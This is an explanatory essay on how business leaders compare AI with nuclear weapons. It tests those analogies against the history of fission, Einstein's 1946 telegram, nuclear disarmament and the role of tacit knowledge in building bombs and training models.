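# Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons by business leaders, and where they fail

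## What is being compared when AI is likened to nuclear weapons?

Business leaders disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is comparable to nuclear weapons. In 2023 Warren Buffett, who then ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, told its shareholders that AI worried him because, as with the atom bomb, nobody would be able to "un-invent" it, according to Fox Business' *Berkshire Hathaway's Charlie Munger shares AI skepticism*. In 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a class at Stanford University that comparing his company's chips to atomic bombs was "stupid", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.

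These statements could both be right, because Buffett was talking about whether people can take back an invention, and Huang was talking about whether governments should stop companies from selling a product abroad. "Nuclear" can mean a weapon, a fuel, a power industry, a wartime project or a set of treaties, and "AI" can mean chips, software, the firms that make them or systems that nobody has built yet. Readers can't judge a comparison between the two until they know which of these things the speaker is comparing.

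### The nuclear side

Nuclear fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons and found much lighter elements among the products. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had escaped to Sweden from Nazi persecution, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, physicists had known for decades that the nucleus held enormous energy but had no clear way to release it, and nobody had expected fission. By March 1939 teams in Paris and New York had measured that a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split further nuclei, in a self-sustaining process called a chain reaction.

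Small groups at universities did the early work with very little money. Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi ran one set of experiments at Columbia University on $6,000 from a government committee. Governments became more involved out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In a secret memorandum of February 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both then in Birmingham, estimated that a bomb would need only about 5 kilograms of pure uranium-235, the rarer form of the metal. Over the next two years, governments drew the research into their own programmes. The American programme became the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from 1942. It tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment. In August, American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

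A power reactor and a bomb use the same reaction, but a reactor releases the energy slowly to generate electricity, while a bomb releases it all at once, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear 101*. They also need different fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and the rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot fuel a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), that share is 3.5 to 5 per cent in fuel for a typical power reactor, 20 per cent or more in "highly enriched" uranium, and usually 90 per cent or more in weapons-grade uranium. Enrichment is hard and expensive because the two forms of uranium are chemically almost identical, but a plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb fuel after some reconfiguring. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which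 forms from uranium in a working reactor and is then chemically separated from the spent fuel.

In policy discussions, "fissile material" usually means uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. (Physicists use "fissile" more strictly. In the National Academies' terminology, it describes any nucleus that sustains a chain reaction with slowed neutrons, and the material used in bombs is "nuclear-explosive material".) According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, lack of this material is the main obstacle to a state or terrorist group building a weapon. That is why so much nuclear policy deals with the material and comparatively little with finished bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that countries do not divert material from peaceful uses to weapons. Each state guards its own material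 against theft.

### The AI side

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, rather than rules that programmers wrote one by one. The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights encode what the model can do.

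A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, but argues that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas models spread cheaply once their weights are out.

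Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. It comes from specialised chips, especially the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs. Training one of the most capable models takes tens of thousands of these chips, or more, for weeks or months. Training therefore depends on bulky, expensive hardware, but the finished model fits on a few disks. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons sometimes mean the hardware and sometimes the model, although the two have very different properties.

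Private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, whereas a government programme under military command built the first bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, lists this among the differences that researchers regularly point out. Another is that a bomb has one purpose, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, like electricity. Some of the gravest comparisons concern superintelligence, a possible system that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work, so they compare the documented history of nuclear weapons with a forecast about AI.

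### How an argument from analogy works

"AI is like the bomb" may be only a figure of speech, but it becomes an argument when someone bases a conclusion on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the general form of such an argument. Two things, S and T, are known to be alike in some ways, and S has a further feature. The conclusion is that T has that feature too, or a similar one. S is the source, the familiar case, and T is the target, the case in question. Here the source is nuclear weapons and the target is AI.

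The conclusion of an analogy never follows with certainty. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might be inhabited. Many analogies support only this kind of modest conclusion, that an idea deserves a closer look. A speaker who wants to show that something is likely, or that a government should act on it, needs more than an analogy of this kind.

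The philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided every analogy into three parts, two of which John Maynard Keynes had already named in 1921. *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates them by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the features they share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as colour, which only the balls have. The neutral analogy consists of features that nobody has yet been able to classify as shared or different, such as the size of target that balls and molecules present when they collide.

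Open features are the useful part of an analogy for a scientist because they suggest what to investigate, and their number falls as knowledge grows. Each may turn out to be shared or not, so an analogy that fits everything checked so far can still fail elsewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked well for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

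An analogy can't be judged by counting the similarities and subtracting the differences, because a real similarity may have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. If one swan matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and the same is true of segments. Swans of the same colour are commonly found in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that congruent line segments are too.

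The likeness must therefore be relevant, and Hesse proposed two conditions for relevance. In the source, the shared features must be causally linked to the feature that the argument carries over, and the known differences must not include any of the source's essential features. The causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause linking those properties to attraction by pointed metal. But Franklin could test his guess, and he immediately asked for the experiment. When a test would be slow or dangerous, the argument has to rely more on the reasons for thinking the likeness is relevant.

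### One argument taken apart

Here is a short argument of a kind that is common in debates about AI.

1. International inspectors check nuclear material.
2. AI is like nuclear technology.
3. Therefore international inspectors should check AI.

The first premise is true, but it is about what inspectors do, and the conclusion is about what they should do. The argument therefore also assumes that nuclear inspection is a good idea, which most people will grant. The conclusion depends mainly on the second premise, which is too vague to support it unless we know in what way AI is supposed to be like nuclear technology.

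Inspectors check nuclear material because a state can move it from a power programme to a weapons programme, and a single weapon can destroy a city. Inspection is feasible because the material is a physical substance that is hard to make, and nobody can build a bomb without it. To repair the argument, the second premise has to be that AI, or some ingredient of AI, is similar in these respects. The table below, modelled on Hesse's, sets out the repaired argument.

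| | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Has civilian and military uses | Has civilian and military uses |
| Known difference | A physical substance that is hard to produce | The finished model is a file that its holder can copy |
| Open feature | A weapon made from it can destroy a city | Could a model cause harm on that scale? |
| Open feature | Inspectors can look for diversion to weapons | Could inspectors find a forbidden use or a forbidden training run? |

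Speakers most readily mention the shared feature in the top row, but it can't support the conclusion alone. Lorries also have civilian and military uses, and no world agency inspects them for that reason. The open features matter far more, and anyone who simply says "AI is like nuclear technology" is treating them as settled. People who reject the comparison must likewise show that the differences they cite affect the conclusion. A model is a file and uranium is a metal, but this defeats the argument only if inspection depends on that difference, and it might not if inspectors could count chips instead.

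### Six claims that business leaders make

The inspection argument is one of at least six conclusions that business leaders draw from the comparison. Each can be right or wrong independently of the others, since a terribly dangerous technology may be easy to inspect, and one that is impossible to take back may be harmless.

Some business leaders compare how much harm AI and nuclear weapons could cause. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote in 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Judging this claim requires evidence about the damage AI might do and the damage nuclear weapons can do.

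In his remark about un-inventing, Buffett claims that the discovery of AI, like that of nuclear weapons, cannot be reversed. He does not estimate how many people either might kill.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has used the comparison to argue for controlling the ingredients of AI. He likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. According to Tom's Hardware, this remark prompted Huang's objection at Stanford. Fissile material would be a closer match for chips than finished weapons are, because it is also an ingredient that a builder needs before making anything.

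In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made a well-known call for inspection. They proposed an international body similar to the IAEA to oversee superintelligence. Their comparison is with a nuclear institution and hardly involves the bomb itself.

Others compare the positions of rival governments. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. They argue for an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence, which prevents an attack by credibly threatening retaliation. In the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither had reason to strike. In the AI version, as Hatz summarises it, a state that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to attack the infrastructure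 it depended on, and might therefore hold back.

A claim about the duties of AI developers compares them with the scientists who built nuclear weapons. In a 2025 podcast interview, Altman likened people building AI to the Manhattan Project scientists looking at their creation and asking what they had done. This comparison raises the question of what the developers owe to everyone else, including whether they should keep building AI.

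## What did Einstein say about how people think, and does it apply to AI?

After saying in 2023 that nobody could un-invent AI, Buffett went on to quote Albert Einstein. As Buffett remembered it, Einstein had said after the atom bomb that it changed everything in the world except how men think. Buffett thought something similar was true of AI, and he used the line again in a CNBC programme broadcast in January 2026.

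Einstein wrote something close to this in a fund-raising telegram, but in context he was making a different point.

### The telegram of May 1946

On 24 May 1946, Einstein sent a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans. He was chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which he and Leo Szilard had set up that year. The National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein* lists the committee's aims as educating the public about the dangers of nuclear weapons, promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy and working towards world peace. The New York Times reported the appeal the next day. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 25. maj 1946*, a Danish chronology of the peace movement, reprints part of that report and names the other signatories from the committee: Szilard, Hans Bethe, Harold Urey and Edward Condon. Bethe, Szilard and Urey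 had worked on the wartime bomb project.

Today in Science History's *Nationwide Quotes* gives a longer extract. Einstein began by describing a crisis that the people in power had not yet noticed. He wrote that the unleashed power of the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking" and that "we thus drift toward unparalleled catastrophe". He said the scientists who had released this power had an overwhelming responsibility to help turn it to mankind's benefit. They asked for $200,000 at once for a nationwide campaign to tell the public that mankind could not survive without "a new type of thinking".

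The famous line is one step in Einstein's argument for donating money. He argued that the atom had changed the world, that thinking had lagged behind, that this gap was leading to catastrophe, and that a campaign could close it. He would have had no reason to ask for money if he had believed that people can't change how they think.

The committee soon wanted more than $200,000, and in November 1946 it opened a campaign for $1,000,000 to publicise six statements of fact about atomic energy, as the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) reported. Einstein (1947) asked for the same sum in a letter the following January, writing that there was no secret and no defence, and that the only possible control lay in the "aroused understanding and insistence" of the world's peoples.

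### What the new thinking was

The phrase "a new type of thinking" is vague, and many people wrote to ask what it meant. Einstein gave a fairly definite answer in *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, an interview with Michael Amrine that the New York Times Magazine published in June 1946. He said that species have to adapt when their habitat changes, and that the bomb had put the human race in a new habitat.

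Einstein thought that atomic bombs meant nations could no longer protect themselves by building up their armies, an old habit that had worked to some extent. Radar could not stop a rocket like the German V-2, and even a defence that took years of research would not be perfect. One atomic warhead would leave Minneapolis looking like Nagasaki. Nor could the United States rely on secrecy, because scientists elsewhere could make the same discoveries. He concluded that nations had to stop competing and secure cooperation, and he considered a world authority, and eventually a world state, necessary for survival.

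Einstein ended the interview by proposing a programme of public education, although its title and some of his remarks might suggest that he blamed a permanent flaw in human beings. He said it was easier to denature plutonium (make it unfit for bombs) than to denature "the evil spirit of man". He was discussing the American plan for international control of atomic energy, which he considered technically sound but not enough by itself. Through public education, he wanted people to discuss the facts in newspapers, schools, churches and town meetings, because American policy depended in the end on "decisions made in the village square". He thought anyone who heard a few facts could understand the danger.

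According to Today in Science History's *Albert Einstein Quotes*, Einstein told the broadcaster Raymond Swing in November 1945 that atomic energy "has not created a new problem" and had merely made an existing one, war, more urgent.

### The letter of 1939

Yahoo Finance's *Warren Buffett Compares AI Risks To Those Posed By Nuclear Weapons* and IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett Compares the Risks of the Rapid Rise of AI* both wrongly date Einstein's remark to the Second World War. The mistake is in the outlets' own wording, since Buffett correctly placed the remark after the bomb when he spoke in 2023. The outlets may have confused the telegram with Einstein's letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, a month before Germany invaded Poland.

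The letter is much more tentative than its reputation suggests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* reproduces the text. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium now seemed almost certain, but that extremely powerful bombs were "conceivable—though much less certain". He wrote that one such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but might be too heavy for aircraft. He recommended that the government keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help to find money for experiments. He said only that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating some of the American work.

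Einstein signed a second letter in March 1940 and otherwise had no part in the bomb project. The government refused him security clearance because he was a German who had supported left-wing causes, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Nuclear Age*. In 1946 he wrote of "we scientists who released this immense power", a description that fits Bethe better than Einstein.

Einstein came to regret the 1939 letter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes him as saying that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail to make a bomb. According to Open Culture's *Albert Einstein Appears in Remarkably Colorized Video*, in 1954 he called the letter the "one great mistake" of his life, but the article gives no source. The well-known remark that he should have become a watchmaker is spurious, according to the quotation researcher Ralph Keyes, whom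 Today in Science History cites. Einstein's regret doesn't mean that he judged badly in 1939. He feared that a rival would get the bomb first, and seven years later he told everyone to abandon that same national competition.

### What Buffett kept and what he left out

Buffett brought up Einstein on 6 May 2023, when an audience member at Berkshire Hathaway's annual meeting asked about AI and robotics. He also said that nothing in AI would replace someone or something, but accounts differ on the word he used. Fox Business reported it as "the gene". Mollman (2023), in *Warren Buffett likens unleashing of A.I. to that of atomic bomb*, reported it as "the G" and then explained artificial general intelligence. The finance professor David Kass recorded it as "Ajit" in his notes, *2023 Berkshire Hathaway Annual Meeting* (Kass, 2023). He is surely right, since Ajit Jain, who oversees Berkshire's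 insurance business, was on the stage.

The three accounts agree on the Einstein line, in which Buffett said AI "can change everything in the world except how men think and behave". In Fox Business's fuller version, he first said he would say the same thing of AI, then corrected himself with "maybe not the same thing, I don't mean that", and finished by calling it "a big step to take".

In 2024 Buffett compared AI to the bomb again, this time without mentioning Einstein. He described AI as a genie "part of the way out of the bottle", in the wording of Axios' *AI is a genie that "scares the hell out of me"* (2024), and said it might do wonderful things or make people wish they had never seen it. In the CNBC programme of January 2026, he said the genie was fully out and mentioned Einstein again. Krasnova's *If you follow the rules of the game it's impossible to lose* notes that CNBC made this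 programme from unreleased interviews, some of them recorded after Buffett decided in 2025 to retire, so his words may be older than the broadcast.

| | What the technology changes | What follows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, telegram, May 1946 | Everything "save our modes of thinking" | A drift towards catastrophe | Pay for a campaign to change thinking |
| Buffett on AI, May 2023 | Everything "except how men think and behave" | "A big step to take" | Nothing proposed |
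| Buffett on the bomb, broadcast January 2026 | Everything "except how people think" | More countries have the bomb | He would spend his fortune to disarm three of them |

Buffett's 2023 version leaves out both the catastrophe and the call to action. It also describes what stays the same differently. Einstein's "modes of thinking" are habits, which people can drop, as he wanted nations to stop seeking safety in larger armies. Buffett's "how men think and behave" sounds more like human nature, which turns Einstein's complaint that people had not yet adapted into an observation that they don't.

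It would be unfair to judge Buffett harshly for this, since he was 92, was answering an unscripted question from memory, and partly withdrew the comparison as he made it. But people discussing AI now repeat the short version of Einstein's remark, which doesn't suggest anything a listener could do.

### What Buffett did about nuclear weapons

Buffett's conduct on nuclear weapons is closer to Einstein's telegram than to his own paraphrase of it. According to Yahoo Finance, the nuclear threat was the first topic that came to mind when he began to think about philanthropy. In Berkshire's 2015 annual report, he named a successful cyber, biological, nuclear or chemical attack on the United States as the one "clear, present, and enduring danger" to the company against which he and his partner Charlie Munger were powerless.

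In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that Buffett advised, pledged $50 million of his money towards a bank of low-enriched uranium, the kind that power reactors use. The IAEA set out two conditions on the pledge, both to be met within two years. The agency had to approve the reserve, and its member states had to contribute another $100 million in cash or the equivalent in uranium. A $10 million commitment from Kuwait took the governments past their target and brought the total to about $157 million, according to NTI's *Warren E. Buffett*. The agency's board then agreed to create the bank, as NTI's *A "Breakthrough" in Global Cooperation to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* announced. Buffett's money was still available, although four years had passed since the pledge, as Investment Week's *Buffett donates $50m in fight against nuclear weapons* noted.

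A country that can count on buying reactor fuel has less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make uranium for a bomb. The fuel bank changes what a government gains by enriching its own uranium, so it can work without changing how the government thinks. Einstein, who complained of too much faith in "legalism, treaties, and mechanisms", might have considered it a modest remedy.

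### Did thinking change after 1945?

The argument that Buffett carries over from the bomb to AI is roughly this.

1. A new technology greatly increases the harm that people can do.
2. People's judgement about using it does not improve.
3. Therefore the danger grows.

The conclusion also assumes that only better judgement limits the harm. The fuel bank is a small counterexample, since it lowers a risk by changing incentives. But the second premise is the one that came from Einstein, and eighty years of history provide evidence about it.

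The premise has held up well if "new thinking" means what Einstein meant by it. There is no world state, and nations still arm against one another. In the January broadcast, Buffett said people's only progress since Einstein's day was to go from one country with the bomb to "eight, going on nine". When he spoke to CNBC (2026) again in March, he put the number at nine and said "we haven't learned to live with it".

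Einstein did see some thinking change, though. In 1946 he wrote that the people in power had not yet perceived the crisis. Nine years later, he still described the Cold War as an "old-style struggle for power," but wrote that "both parties know and admit" that actual war would doom mankind. The later remarks come from an address he left unfinished when he died in April 1955, quoted by Today in Science History.

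The theory of deterrence grew out of that knowledge. Under mutually assured destruction, each side prepared for a war it could not win, so that the other would never start one. This was a new type of thinking, because generals had always prepared for wars in order to win them. Einstein would not have welcomed it, because he didn't believe nations could prepare for war and for a world community at the same time.

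Deterrence also requires the other side to believe that the person in charge would retaliate even when it had become pointless. Buffett told CNBC that he once asked a former president what he would have done if Soviet missiles had already been in the air. Launching American missiles could no longer have saved anyone and would have killed millions more people. The former president said he had thought about it every day in office and believed he would have launched, because that was the policy.

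No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although Einstein feared one would. He told Amrine that people get used to the idea that a weapon used once can be used again. He thought that in perhaps five years several nations would have bombs and it would be too late to avoid disaster. Five years later, only the United States and the Soviet Union had them, and American governments went on to fight in Korea and Vietnam without using the bomb against enemies who had none. Scholars often explain this restraint partly by the "nuclear taboo", a norm that made leaders regard nuclear use as out of the question. But the enemies in both wars had Soviet backing, so fear of retaliation might be explanation enough.

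Or the world may just have been lucky. Buffett told CNBC about close calls, including one in which a training tape loaded by mistake looked like a real attack. He said that the planet could no longer expect even another 500 years. If the average wait for a nuclear disaster is 500 years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance is 1 in 500, and the chance of getting through 80 years safely is about 85 per cent. Even at a yearly chance of 1 in 100, it is about 45 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear war are what one would expect if leaders had learned restraint, but they would not be very surprising even if they had not.

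The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports Buffett's second premise. People changed how they thought about using the bomb, but mostly did not change how they thought about rival nations.

### AI works on the thing that the bomb left alone

Einstein said nuclear power had changed everything except thinking. He was right about the bomb, which gave people something new to think about but didn't do any thinking for them. Taken literally, Buffett's version is wrong about AI, because thinking is the first thing AI affects. A model can read, translate and check text, which are all parts of thinking, and it might draft the president's briefing. When Bill Gates showed Buffett ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in early 2023, Buffett was impressed that it could check every legal opinion "since the beginning of time", according to Fox Business. He told a local television station that it could translate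 the Constitution into Spanish in one second, though it couldn't tell jokes, as Mollman reported.

More charitably, when Buffett said "think and behave", he may have meant motives such as greed, fear and the wish to get ahead of a rival. AI could transform how people read and write without changing these. His favourite example fits this reading. By 2024 he had seen a deepfake, a convincing AI-made imitation, in which his own likeness delivered a message he had never given. Scamming had always been part of American life, he said in remarks reported by Axios, and it was now going to be "the growth industry of all time". Deepfakes give swindlers a new tool, but the swindlers' motive and their victims' trust in a familiar face are the same as before.

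But a tool like this still changes what people believe, and judgement depends on belief. A deepfake of Buffett asked the first question at Berkshire's annual meeting in May 2026. Buffett told CNBC afterwards that the worst case would be a really good imitation of a president, and that this was particularly frightening when nine or so countries have nuclear weapons. In the missile attack he had imagined in March, the president has ten minutes to decide and must rule out a flock of geese or a misplaced training tape. A forged voice or video would be one more thing to rule out, so AI could make nuclear weapons more dangerous.

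These anecdotes and worries don't measure how often people fall for a fake. An AI system's persuasiveness also doesn't show whether it harms judgement, because it can talk people out of false beliefs as well as into them. To find out, a researcher would have to compare people who had talked to the system with people who had not, and check whether the first group's beliefs had become more or less accurate.

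Einstein also said that many people "fell out of the habit of doing their own thinking" during the war because they had to do what they were told. Someone who relies on a model to read and reason for them could lose the same habit, and more comfortably. Researchers could test this by letting people work with a model for some months, then taking it away and seeing what they can still do. A drop in unaided skill would be a warning, but it would not prove harm, since people who use calculators may get worse at mental arithmetic while getting more sums right. It would be more worrying if people stopped noticing the model's mistakes.

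The second premise is therefore much less stable for AI than it was for the bomb. Buffett's version assumes that people's judgement stays the same as their power grows. If AI helps people to check claims and foresee consequences, their judgement may improve too, and his version is too gloomy. If AI mostly deceives them or does their thinking badly, their judgement will get worse, and his version understates the problem.

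Einstein's remedy is also harder to apply to AI. He wanted citizens to learn the facts from newspapers, teachers and neighbours, and to press their government until it acted. The bomb itself did not affect how people learned or discussed the facts, but AI could. It could help them understand a technical subject that few of them have studied. It could also mislead them, for example with a fake recording of Einstein giving a speech he never gave.

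## Does "we cannot un-invent it" hold for the bomb and for AI?

Buffett has made this argument three times. In 2023 he told shareholders that a technology able to do "all kinds of things" worried him because nobody could un-invent it. He thought the Americans had a very good reason to build the atom bomb, but wondered whether unleashing it was good "for the next 200 years of the world", Mollman reported. In 2024 he said he knew no way to get the nuclear genie back into the bottle, and that AI was similar because it was "going to be done by somebody", according to Axios. In the programme broadcast in January 2026, he said that even the cleverest people in AI admit they don't know where it is going. He said that might be all right for Columbus, who could "always turn around and go back", but that the genie was out of the bottle, according to IBTimes UK.

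Columbus did turn around, and he was back in Spain by March 1493. His return gave Europe the news of what he had found, and he couldn't make anyone forget the route.

"We cannot un-invent it" can mean that people can't erase the knowledge, that they can't give up the technology, or that they can't limit its spread. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. For example, chemists still know how to make CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but in 1987 governments agreed to phase them down, and industry has almost stopped making them.

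### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

The physics of fission is in every university library, and nobody expects it to disappear. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh accepted this but argued that physics alone is not enough to build a bomb. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down in words or symbols, from tacit knowledge, which they can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. People mostly pass on tacit knowledge in person, so it can be lost if they die before anyone has learned it from them.

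If designing a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, a long enough halt would destroy some of that knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that about two generations would be long enough. After that, people could still build nuclear weapons, but they would have to reinvent them, because the surviving documents would not contain everything they needed to know.

Their best evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. According to the version of the article in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), the physicists had the basic idea of the bomb by early 1943. Eugene Wigner warned his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because, once they had the plutonium, the rest would be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, who would become its director, had guessed that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By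 1945 Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as learning to mould high explosive into precise shapes without cracks or bubbles.

Other countries found copying hard too. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that would destroy Nagasaki. Stalin gave the work of copying it top priority, but Soviet designers still needed four years. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, notes that this was slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies, but after some fifteen years of work it still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended its programme in 1991. One inspector suggested that the Iraqi design might explode if dropped.

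These delays don't measure the effect of tacit knowledge alone, because both countries also had to produce fissile material. Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and the Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating war. MacKenzie concedes that nobody can tell how long the design work would have taken if the material had been ready from the start.

He and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that their computer programs left out important parts of the physics, and that they considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Most of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive for saying so, since designers who rely on judgement need tests to train it. But the few who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered.

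A stronger objection is that later builders would know that a bomb works, which the scientists at Los Alamos did not. They would also know which materials and which two basic designs had succeeded, so they could skip much of the searching. Even if every weapons laboratory had closed, engineers at nuclear power stations would still learn to handle fissile material, and makers of armour-piercing weapons would still learn to shape explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise these points themselves, and they admit that a builder content with a crude weapon might need much less skill.

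Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Experts considered their design workable. However, the physicists never had to build the bomb, and MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect the difficulties to start at that stage.

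Even if all the tacit knowledge disappeared, rebuilding the bomb might not take long. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested the first bomb 27 months later. A rich country with fissile material and modern computers would probably not need much longer. That delay could still matter in a crisis. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, who warned that a disarmed state might find it "terribly hard to re-learn" what it once knew. But Buffett is close to right about the knowledge, since people could lose some of it, though not enough to make the bomb unbuildable.

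### Countries have given up bombs without forgetting them

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Its president, F. W. de Klerk, revealed the program publicly in 1993, and IAEA inspectors checked that the weapons were gone. The engineers who had built them still knew how, but the government had decided that it no longer wanted the weapons, as the Cold War ended and apartheid began to break down.

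The largest arsenals have shrunk too. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimated that 12,187 were left in January 2026, a fall of more than four-fifths. But the number available for use has started to rise. About 9,745 of the remaining warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The total has kept falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired.

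No other country has given up weapons it built itself. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union, but Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Disarmament is therefore possible but rare, and governments that still think the bomb protects them have kept it.

The opinion article *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, in Common Dreams, uses failed ideas to show that people can abandon a technology without forgetting how to make it. Teller wanted to dig seaports with hydrogen bombs, and Freeman Dyson and others spent years designing a rocket driven by nuclear explosions. But hardly anyone wanted the seaports or the rocket, whereas nine governments want their nuclear weapons. Buffett seems to accept that some of them could change their minds, since he has talked of spending his fortune to disarm three of them.

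Some forms of disarmament are also harder to reverse than others. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes disarmament as "unmaking" a system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for. A country that put its warheads in storage could return them to service within days, but one that had converted its factories, let its designers retire and stopped thinking of itself as a nuclear power would need years to rearm, even if it had kept every blueprint.

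### The bomb spread more slowly than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having any, and India, which had tested a device but called it peaceful. Today there are nine, about half the number Kennedy thought possible by 1975, though Buffett took the growing count as proof that people had made no progress.

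Several things slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of what a country needs besides the will to build them: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, processing plants, money, institutions that can run a huge construction project, and somewhere to test. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, most countries promised never to acquire the weapons. Some, such as Japan and West Germany, could probably have built them but relied on American protection instead.

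It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, but MacKenzie considered control over fissile material the most prominent barrier. He thought tacit knowledge mattered in practice because, if smugglers could sell the material, the remaining protection would be whatever the buyers didn't know how to do.

### A finished model is easier to copy than a bomb

The basic methods of AI are as permanent as the physics of fission. Researchers have published them for decades, including in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. But papers aren't enough to build a frontier model, just as Fuchs's sketch wasn't enough to build a bomb. A company also needs many scarce chips and people with experience training large models, who know, for instance, what to do when a run on thousands of chips starts to go wrong halfway through. If every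 company stopped training such models for a generation, some of this skill would fade.

But nobody needs that skill to use a model that already exists. Soviet designers had a description of the American bomb and still had to build one, while a person who copies a model's weights has the model itself. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's terms, the weights are explicit knowledge because a computer file can hold all of them, even though the engineers who produced them relied on tacit knowledge.

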